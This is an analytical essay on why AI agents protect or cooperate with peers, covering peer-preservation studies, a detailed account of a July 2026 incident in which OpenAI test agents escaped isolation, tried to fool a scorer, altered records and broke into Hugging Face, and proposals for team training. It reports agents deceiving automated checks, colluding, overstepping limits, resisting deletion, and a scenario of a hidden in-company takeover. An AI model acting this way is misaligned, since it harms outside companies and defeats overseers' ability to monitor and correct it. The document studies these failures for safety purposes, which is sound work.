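A model might protect a peer for at least three reasons. It may be loyal to other AI systems, reluctant to harm anyone or anything, including an AI, or imitating the many human stories in which people stand by their colleagues. A post from Duke University (2026) attributes versions of the last two explanations to the original study's researchers. They suggest that safety training against causing harm may generalize too far, so that a model also treats deleting a working AI as harm.

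The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | An AI or a human colleague is at risk | An ordinary tool is at risk | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to AI systems | Protects the AI more | Does not protect it | Saying that the colleague is human |
| Reluctance to harm | Protects both | Protects it only if its loss would hurt someone | Showing that the shutdown harms nobody |
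| Imitation of human text | Does what people do in similar stories | Does what people do in similar stories | Changing the story or the training text |

The replication's results are more consistent with reluctance to harm than with loyalty. So are the results of an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 10% of runs when the memory held nothing important, but in 54% when it held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agents could have protected the notes by telling the person about them, so concern for the clinic does not fully excuse their resistance.

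In another of the researchers' comparisons, agents labelled transcripts that would help train a lie detector. They passed off deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, but in only 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. They protected themselves more than others, but the researchers combined the results for other agents and humans, so we can't tell from the 7% whether they favoured either group.

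In the other comparison, agents decided which services to keep after a budget cut. They wrongly protected an ordinary software tool in 64% of runs and themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Loyalty to AI systems cannot explain why they protected the tool. They may have been reluctant to remove any service that seemed useful.

Reluctance to harm, however, cannot explain why models followed a wrong AI majority, because disagreeing would not have harmed any peer. Imitation can explain this better. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants, wrote favourably about their own group and unfavourably about others. Some models with further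 training did too.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, give more direct evidence that training text can change how a model treats people. They trained copies of one model on articles about how people use AI. The articles covered the same tasks, but one set described users who wanted to help others and another described users who wanted to exploit others. Each copy then played a game in which it could send up to $10 to a partner. The amount tripled on the way, and the partner could return some of it.

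The copy that had read about exploitative users was especially wary of people who use AI assistants. When the record showed ten fair exchanges, it sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to an AI user. The copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 to each. When the record showed ten unfair exchanges, the wary copy sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. This suggests that it distrusted people rather than the risk of losing money. A second model showed a similar but weaker pattern.

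Imitation can also be compatible with the other two explanations, because it describes where a habit came from, while loyalty and reluctance to harm describe what the habit is. A model could learn real favouritism from human stories, and that origin would not make the driver any safer. Knowing the origin would still help a developer, who could try changing the training text.

A general reluctance to harm or remove things currently explains the shutdown experiments better than loyalty to AI systems does. The best evidence for favouritism towards AI comes from the conformity experiment, where the effect was small and largely disappeared when the models reasoned first. We can't infer from either result what agents would do after long training as a team.

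### Isolating the effect of team training

In all of these studies, the researchers told existing models about a group, a partner or a shared history, rather than training agents together. Soffer and colleagues suggest that multi-agent training could strengthen favouritism towards AI peers because it rewards agents for collaborating, but they did not test this.

The replication of the peer-preservation study compared three stages in the training of one small model, OLMo-3-7B. The combined rate of protective misbehaviour stayed at 15% to 18% across the stages, but the model made fewer attempts to save a peer's weights and more often behaved well only when it thought someone was watching. An inspector who counts only one kind of misbehaviour could therefore mistake a shift from one kind to another for an improvement. All three stages belonged to ordinary training as an assistant, so the comparison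 doesn't test the effect of working in a team.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the delivery task for the same number of steps, one with another learning agent as its partner and the other with a fixed program. Both would then play the partner-label game. The second copy is needed for comparison because any further training might change how a model treats people, even training without another learning agent.

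Suppose the team-trained copy helps "AI" partners 90% of the time and "humans" 70%, as in the first example, while the other copy helps them 88% and 80% of the time. The gaps are 20 and 8 points, so learning alongside another agent accounts for an estimated

20 − 8 = 12 points

With 200 independent trials for each label and each copy, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points. With 800 trials each, it narrows to about 7 to 17. The inspector would also need to repeat the training several times, because two copies can learn different behavior by chance.

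## Checking a real group for interests of its own

That experiment would need only two agents. In July 2026, a group of about 1,200 agents formed by accident during a test at OpenAI, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Each had its own task and score, and nobody had asked them to cooperate.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and private reasoning. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, also covers the months before the attack.

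### What happened

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Some of their tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could never yield the flag. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a note in a software service that all the agents shared, asking for ideas. Others found the note and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

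Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent most of their effort over the next few days trying to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

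The agents escaped their isolation by exploiting flaws in shared software. Some also altered the records of their own actions in small trials, aiming to find a way to deceive the scorer. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on live systems and copied four private code repositories. Most agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

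### How the agents worked together

Agents usually shared what they found, even when sharing didn't help with their own task. An agent could have used the board's discoveries while working only on its own problem, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding and very few explicit trades. One agent reasoned that it might be unfair to keep a discovery from others who had their own tasks and deadlines. It also noted that nobody had told the agents to help each other and that the board was risky.

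The agent that started the board soon met another that had the same task but could use much more computation. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which became the group's main coordinator. The coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents that received one often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy. The hierarchy was loose because the coordinator issued only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and new agents often chose their own work.

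Agents invented rules to avoid spoiling each other's work. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to wait, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

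Agents also often broke these rules. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent.

On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same sender. Nineteen agents posted keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

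### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could make an agent fail its own task. A few could produce results only after an agent submitted its answer, which ended its run. Others could destroy the program that the agent had to break into. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to honour its commitment, saying that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". In its private reasoning, the first agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that fairness and the benefit to others outweighed this. The investigators did not establish whether it took part. In another experiment, a volunteer that had agreed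 to risk a crash never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

What these sacrifices reveal about the agents' ties depends on how much they had to lose. Hamilton's rule can be adapted to this case, with c as the agent's own chance of passing and b as the number of extra passes it expects others to gain. Suppose an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each, so that b is 3. An agent with a 90% chance of passing would need a tie to the others of more than 0.3 to give up its run:

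r > c / b = 0.9 / 3 = 0.3

An agent that put its own chance at 3% would need a tie of only just over 0.01.

Many of the agents that accepted were closer to the second case. The group called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the improper route, because the group expected the scorer to find this in the record and fail the agent. One poisoned agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. Others urged it to end the run, and it agreed after judging that its chance was perhaps already near zero. Its sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of devotion to the group.

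The agent that had invented one type of experiment did the opposite, deleting its own experiment minutes before submitting. It expected to pass, so the risk to its task seemed too great for the likely benefit.

Having nothing to lose explains other cases less well. Some agents ran experiments that could have interfered with their scoring, even though they noted that only others would benefit. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a LessWrong post, cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately and still helped the group. These agents seem to have given at least some weight to the others' success.

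### Why they joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
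| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But a way to fool the scorer would have helped everyone on the board, including the agent that found it, so the 97 could include both agents that cared only about themselves and agents that cared about the whole group.

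Most agents needed little persuasion. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. They often recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment. One acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". This resembles the conformity experiments, in which models followed an AI majority that was wrong, although the majority in this case was breaking into a company.

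### How they treated people

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, none of which went on to alert a person. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face but saw no user to notify. Some raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the responsible authority. For example, an agent that found an exposed private key asked the other agents to contain the problem urgently.

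A few agents showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, but it kept using stolen credentials.

In another case, an agent gained access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It asked the group for consent. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean unwanted contact with a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent used the same handle as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to extract data from the company's servers.

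If that agent had been weighing harm to outsiders, it should have objected more strongly to the break-in than to a polite email. It seems more likely that it was following a learned rule against manipulating people, which applied once a particular person was involved. Similarly, agents in the school simulation described earlier treated outsiders better when they believed they were dealing with humans. Hugging Face's staff and users were people too, but the agents mostly dealt with servers, files and access keys.

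The agents seldom tried to hide from people. They sometimes gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions, but most of the deception they planned was aimed at automated systems, including the scorer and the security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They were therefore far more indifferent to people than hostile to them, though they still harmed Hugging Face.

### Scoring the group

The earlier checklist for groups of agents can help show what held this group together. The ratings below are rough because nobody ran the checklist's tests on the agents.

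| Condition | Evidence from the incident | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model | High |
| Policing | Agents used holds, vetoes and signatures but often ignored them | Weak |
| Shared fate | Each agent had its own score, but they all expected the same obstacle | Partial |
| Inheritance | Agents passed on notes and tools, and a later model reused some of what they left | Moderate |

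High relatedness may have made cooperation easier as well as more attractive. Agents often understood terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The policing was mainly meant to stop agents from interfering with each other's work. It had little to do with selfishness, and the investigators describe no penalty for an agent that refused to help. The agents kept sharing even though enforcement was poor. They therefore differ from Frank's heavily policed strangers, whose cooperation would collapse without enforcement.

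The agents' outcomes were only partly linked. A general way of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent still running, but an agent that had submitted its answer gained nothing from later discoveries. Their outcomes would have been linked much more closely if a developer had scored the whole group together.

Agents inherited from their predecessors in several ways. The founder's notes let its successor start from a more advanced position, and later arrivals picked up the group's conventions. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an OpenAI system.

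Agents may also have inherited habits less visibly, through training. OpenAI says that the main model trained while earlier agents already had a message board. OpenAI wiped that board on July 6, and agents built a new one within two days of the tests' restart. They could not have learned the habit from the deleted messages, so it may have survived in the model itself.

### Did the group have an aim of its own?

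A collective with its own interests would pursue an aim that nobody assigned, and continue as members came and went. The agents met part of this standard. Nobody had told them to fool the scorer, and the effort continued for days while some agents finished and hundreds of new ones joined. The group also built things that were not tied to any one task, such as shared tools and a system for tracking when the agents' computers restarted.

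But the aim came from the members' assignments. Each agent was trying to pass its test, and the large projects were means to that end. The main coordinator took an interest in the attack because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when agents found no connection, as a group would if it valued the attack only as a means. Some agents reused old keys on July 19, but this doesn't show that the aim survived, because they could have used the keys without adopting the purpose of whoever left them.

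Models in the peer-preservation experiments acted to keep another model running, whereas agents in this group asked one another to risk ending their runs. One agent approved an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Putting the group's progress ahead of a member's survival is closer to how a body treats its cells. But a research team with a deadline might treat equipment it no longer needs the same way, and the investigators' evidence isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

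### Other explanations

#### Impossible tasks

The software developer Simon Willison identifies the impossible tasks as what set off the trouble. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

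Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Frustration and time explain why agents looked for shortcuts, but not why an agent would help others even when that left it worse off.

#### A common objective

Nearly every agent on the board faced the same imagined check, so each could gain from the others' research. This explains much of the sharing without assuming any loyalty, and it fits the motives of the 100 joiners. But it cannot explain why agents ran experiments whose results arrived only after their own runs had ended.

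#### Near-identical copies

An agent that expects its copies to reason as it does might treat its choice as a policy for all of them. Suppose 100 copies each have a 10% chance of passing, and one copy can raise the others' chances to 15% by giving up its own run. A copy that did not yet know which role it would get would have a chance of

0.99 × 15% ≈ 14.9%

so it would favour the policy even if it were selfish. The difficulty comes later, when a recruiter asks a particular copy to give up its 10%. Only a commitment to the policy, or some concern for the others, gives it a reason to agree.

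*Liquid intelligence*, another LessWrong post, disputes this explanation. It cites the earlier experiment in which models played against themselves and a small replication with GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident. But the post contradicts itself about the result by stating that models cooperate more when they know they are playing against themselves, which would support the explanation it rejects. Sol also accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, so tests on it reveal little about the main model.

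The post proposes instead that agents lack a firm boundary between themselves and others, and absorb another agent's text into their own work. That might explain why newcomers joined in so quickly. It fits less well with agents that signed messages to prove who they were, or with the volunteer that hesitated to give up its budget.

#### Training to collaborate

OpenAI trains its models to delegate tasks and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It believes agents generalised from this training when they began to use improvised channels. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the main model, and OpenAI says training reinforced the behaviour.

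*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* goes further and suggests that OpenAI gave teams of agents a shared reward. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a problem, so the team can expect one correct answer. If one agent gives up its own answer to explore, and this raises the others' chances to 40%, the team can expect 1.6. With a shared reward, every agent gains, including the one that gave up its answer, so training would strengthen the habit. With separate rewards, that agent's expected reward would drop from 0.2 to zero. The agents had separate scores in July, but they might still have acted on a habit from training.

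This would explain the sacrifices better than the other accounts, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided rewards in that training. The post points out that Anthropic's agents cooperated less smoothly in separate experiments, which suggests that intelligence alone does not produce such teamwork. But those were different models in a different setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of how OpenAI trained its models.

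A commenter on the post offered a simpler account, in which training rewards agents for following instructions they find in their surroundings, much as ants follow scent trails. If that is right, sacrifice should depend on how hard a recruiter pushes, whereas if shared rewards had shaped the agents, it should depend on how much an agent thinks the group will gain. The incident includes examples of both, as the commenter acknowledged.

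#### No obvious route to a person

The agents may have stayed silent towards humans because they had no user to talk to and nobody had given them a way to report problems. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents did not look for one, even when they remarked that it was missing. Agents that got into another company's servers had shown great ingenuity in getting round other obstacles. They could also have refused without a way to report problems, as one of them did.

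*Liquid intelligence* argues that general altruism cannot explain the incident, because the agents helped each other but showed no similar concern for the people at OpenAI. The vetoed email and the restraint over Hugging Face's machines complicate this a little, but the incident is still hard to reconcile with the hope that cooperation among agents extends to humans by itself. Within hours, agents were helping hundreds of others they didn't know, but protection for people depended on a few individual objections.

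### What the evidence leaves out

OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, and selected nearly all of them by searching for agents that had interacted with the message board. The transcripts therefore show how agents behaved once they found the group, but little about the tens of thousands that never joined. An agent that noticed something wrong early on and kept to its task might not appear among them.

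The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, so it may have made them seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. The investigators found no sign that it had lied, but they could not rule this out. They did not have time to check the classification of the 100 joiners carefully, so the difference between 97 and 21 is more reliable than either figure.

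The most important gap concerns training, because the investigators and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose. OpenAI has also deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not rerun the situation with separate strangers, a different reward or a clear way to report problems. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Nobody outside the company can therefore determine how much of the cooperation came from multi-agent training, or whether that training weakened the agents' concern for people.

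### A warning or an outlier?

Cotra's personal assessment of the incident is among the most alarming. She considers it more than halfway from the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests its code had to pass, to a full AI takeover. She worries that a future group could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it, and draw in newer and more capable models as the company hands them more of its work. In late August 2026, she thought agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. The end of Patel's interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, discusses the incident as perhaps the clearest warning anyone will get.

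OpenAI describes the same events as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and peer influence. It also stresses that it had turned off many of its usual safeguards for the test. In a later evaluation, its standard instructions and software for released products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

The attack was more of an outlier in its scale than in the behaviour behind it. OpenAI says agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in training as well as in tests. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier message board and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Wijk and colleagues say other companies' agents have reportedly built similar boards.

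Cotra's estimate also has weaknesses. There is no agreed scale for judging whether an incident is halfway to a takeover, and these agents showed little interest in anything beyond their tests. She worries that the next group may not be so narrowly focused. The agents in July were trying to fool a scorer and left a long trail for human investigators. She thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead.

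## Changing the training or the group so that humans are included

No agent in the July incident lost points for harming Hugging Face, and none had the job of protecting outsiders. Developers can change both, and they can also choose whom agents serve, what values they start with and how closely they work together.

### Putting people into the training group

The most direct change is to have people take part in training and count their losses in the agents' reward. But real people alone could not supply enough practice. The agents that learned to cook in constantly changing kitchens trained for 3 billion steps, which would take one person about 95 years at one step a second. Developers therefore have to train agents mostly with simulated people and test them with real ones.

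This works only if the simulated people lose points from whatever harms real people. Suppose the delivery company adds the driver's losses to the agents' shared score at full weight. Granting the twelfth hour gains the agents 3 − 1 = 2 points and takes 10 from the driver, so the total is 2 − 10 = −8 and training discourages it. If the simulator records exhaustion as a loss of only 1 point, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and training rewards granting the hour. A simulator built from company records could understate the loss in this way if real drivers accepted long shifts because they were afraid to refuse.

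People also adjust to how agents treat them. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated this with players whose strategies evolved over thousands of generations. In groups of five, each player could pay 1 point into a fund. The fund grew by a factor of m and all five players shared it equally, so a contributor got back m/5 points from its own contribution. Contributing therefore paid off only when m was at least 5.

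The researchers then replaced a fraction ρ of each player's four neighbours with AI agents. Agents that always contributed left the threshold at 5. When players could control the agents, they made the agents contribute and still kept their own points. When the agents copied the player's own choice, the threshold fell to

m = 5 / (1 + 4ρ)

or about 1.7 when half the neighbours were agents. In this model, unconditional generosity gives people no reason to help one another, while reciprocity does. Such agents would still need an exception for exhausted drivers, whose refusals look like defection.

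### Making one agent responsible for outsiders

Agents that protect people when working alone can neglect them when working as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either a single agent or a team of agents (one manager and eight programmers) build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

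Nobody could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between patients and money. Like the driver, the patients had no part in making a decision that affected them.

The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams built from Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for the model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the last two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

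Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Each programmer in a team built one part. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less harm. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

The researchers tried several changes to the team. In one, they named a programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged across models, and how much of the gain came with more testing and with noticing and fixing more problems.

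| Change to the ordinary team | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with one agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Write a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Name a lead and write a document | 31.8 | 62% |

Unlike the lead, the document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious about their own part. Combining the two was the most reliable change, and it also helped in the worst runs. In a separate test where teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead made one model's proposals more ethical than those the model wrote alone.

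Spreading the duty across the team was much less successful. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having them review one another's work with safety in mind. If a company wants agents to guard against harm to outsiders, it should therefore give the job to a particular agent.

The percentages in the last column are less certain than the gains. Teams were not randomly assigned to test or fix their programs, so the teams that did may have differed from the others in other ways, and the link was weaker in the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, and the instructions always mentioned the safety goal. If a delivery team's instructions never mention drivers, its lead might have no safety goal to enforce.

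Training could also undo the benefit. A lead that shares the parcel score loses 2 points each time it blocks a driver's twelfth hour, so further training would teach it to allow those hours. The company should score the lead separately, using audits of harm to drivers, and penalise needless blocks so that it doesn't block everything. The lead also needs a way to penalise other agents, such as cutting off their computing power, much as soybeans cut off unhelpful bacteria.

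### Choosing whom each agent serves

The delivery company could give each driver a personal agent, or have one agent serve the dispatcher and all the drivers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something they shared. The scenarios involved a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

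A single agent for everyone usually did better than a team with one agent per person. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single agent and 30% as a team, while the smaller Sonnet 5 achieved 32% and 12%. In the software queue, Opus 5 achieved 92% as a single agent and 81% as a team.

When the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted dropped from 66% to 10%. Agents from some other developers cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a developer who looks only at the group's total score could reward agents for overriding people.

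Some requests also didn't arrive in time. In the group orders and bookings, one person asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but it received the message before committing in only 47% to 67% of runs. In more than half of the runs with Claude teams, an agent also made an unsupported claim about a person.

The best remedy depended on the setting. Adding a team lead helped in the computing budget setting. In the group orders and bookings, letting only a lead check out worked about as well as repeating the failed run. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while repeating them fixed 46%. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

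These results favour having one agent plan all the shifts, provided drivers are among the people it serves. A driver's refusal then reaches the agent that makes the decision. But the agent also has more power over drivers, and a mistake in how it weighs their interests affects all of them. It could achieve a high total by giving one driver every unpleasant shift, so the company should check each driver's outcome as well as the average.

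Personal agents could protect drivers better if each could veto a shift. But they might fail to use that veto, as the inactive agents did with the computing budget. Neither arrangement protects people whom no agent serves, such as children on the delivery route. One way to include outsiders is to count their outcomes, as Paliskara and colleagues did in the clinic. They treated an urgent booking as successful only if the patient who lost the original appointment also got a new one.

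### Training values directly

Developers cannot list everyone whom agents might affect, so it would help if agents cared about people in general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to teach this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of runs.

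The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

They then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These examples produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the test had not improved results on separate audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate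 of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

The delivery company could similarly train the shift agent to advise a human dispatcher about overworked drivers, then test whether the agent refuses to schedule a driver for a twelfth hour when it makes the decision itself. A refusal would be stronger evidence of concern for drivers than one learned from examples of twelfth hours.

Agents may not keep these values in every role. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests that Claude was partly playing another character. An agent called "Shift Planner 7" might likewise drift from the character its developer trained. The researchers also showed that improvements from training on documents about Claude's values survived later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their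 methods would protect a model whose rewards encourage misconduct, as a score based only on parcels could.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in more realistic tests. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer should not assume that values will carry over.

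*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a mathematical model of when training in some situations carries over to others. A developer trains an agent in some situations, and the agent adjusts its preferences in response, then follows the adjusted preferences everywhere else. The best training in this model overcorrects. For example, to get an agent to refuse twelfth hours in new situations, a company might teach it to refuse eleventh hours in the simulator. But if the developer cannot rule out any pattern of preferences, relying on this carry-over has no benefit, because the agent's preferences may have changed only in the situations where it trained.

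The safest order is therefore values training, then team training, then a test of whether the values survived. The shift agent may know how to give excellent advice about tired drivers and still learn to exhaust them if that earns it more reward.

### Keeping the group loose

The last change is to weaken the bonds between agents by mixing different models and limiting their contact. This might make it harder for agents to develop shared habits that harm people, and it can also help them do their work.

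*Groups of AI agents underuse resources* illustrates the problem with copies. 

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) fully describes the experiment, in which nine agents each chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. The agents received identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. In all 24 runs with one model, every agent chose A after reading that it was working again, so the group completed six jobs per run and left B idle. If each agent had instead chosen A at random with 75% probability, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs per run on average. Agents running different models might also spread out across the services, or they might share the same preference.

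Variety also makes checks more reliable. Suppose three agents review each shift, and each agent misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful shifts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 10% if the agents are copies that make identical mistakes. Real models fall between these two cases because they learn from much of the same text.

Limiting contact between agents can worsen their performance. When Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from messaging each other about the computing budget, the Opus 5 team's result fell from 30% to 7% of the best possible. In the clinic, however, the Opus 5 team succeeded more often without messaging (81.0%) than with it (69.5%). Clinic agents could still read shared patient notes, so a company might replace private messages with a common record that people can inspect.

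Less contact among agents can also make a team less safe. In the sepsis task, the group chat narrowed the gap for two of the models, perhaps because agents could raise problems that involved more than one agent's part. A limit on contact that is stated but not enforced may also fail, as the July agents' message board showed.

#### The case for a close-knit group

A cohesive group could be easier to align as a whole. If its members share one aim, the developer has one aim to correct instead of hundreds. The developer can also learn more about the other copies by testing one, and can correct them all at once. A less cohesive group can also harm people without any member intending it, as when an agent places an order before reading someone's request.

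But cohesion strengthens whatever aim the group has, including a harmful one. The earlier inequality for harmed outsiders gives a way to weigh this. An agent's safety margin for a particular favour is how far γ, its concern for the person, exceeds the level at which it starts to refuse:

margin = γ − (r × b − c) / h

where b, c and h are the favour's benefit, cost and harm, as before. Suppose that before team training, the agent's tie to its partner, r, is 0.5 and γ is 0.3. For the twelfth hour, the margin is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. If training raises r to 1 and lowers γ only slightly, to 0.25, the margin falls to 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Most of the loss comes from the agents' closer bond, so a developer who measured only their concern for people would miss it.

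Developers should therefore start with a loose group and bind it more closely only while this margin stays well above zero. This gives up some teamwork early on, but a safety lead, clear instructions and shared records can restore much of the lost performance without making agents more loyal to each other.

### A procedure for developers

The order of the steps matters, because a developer cannot measure the starting model after training has changed it.

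**Before training**

1. List everyone the agents could harm, including people they will never deal with. Check that the simulator records those losses, and do not start if it leaves out a serious one.
2. Measure r and γ in the starting model with one-sided choices like the one in the kitchen. Repeat the test with data that identifies people only by number.
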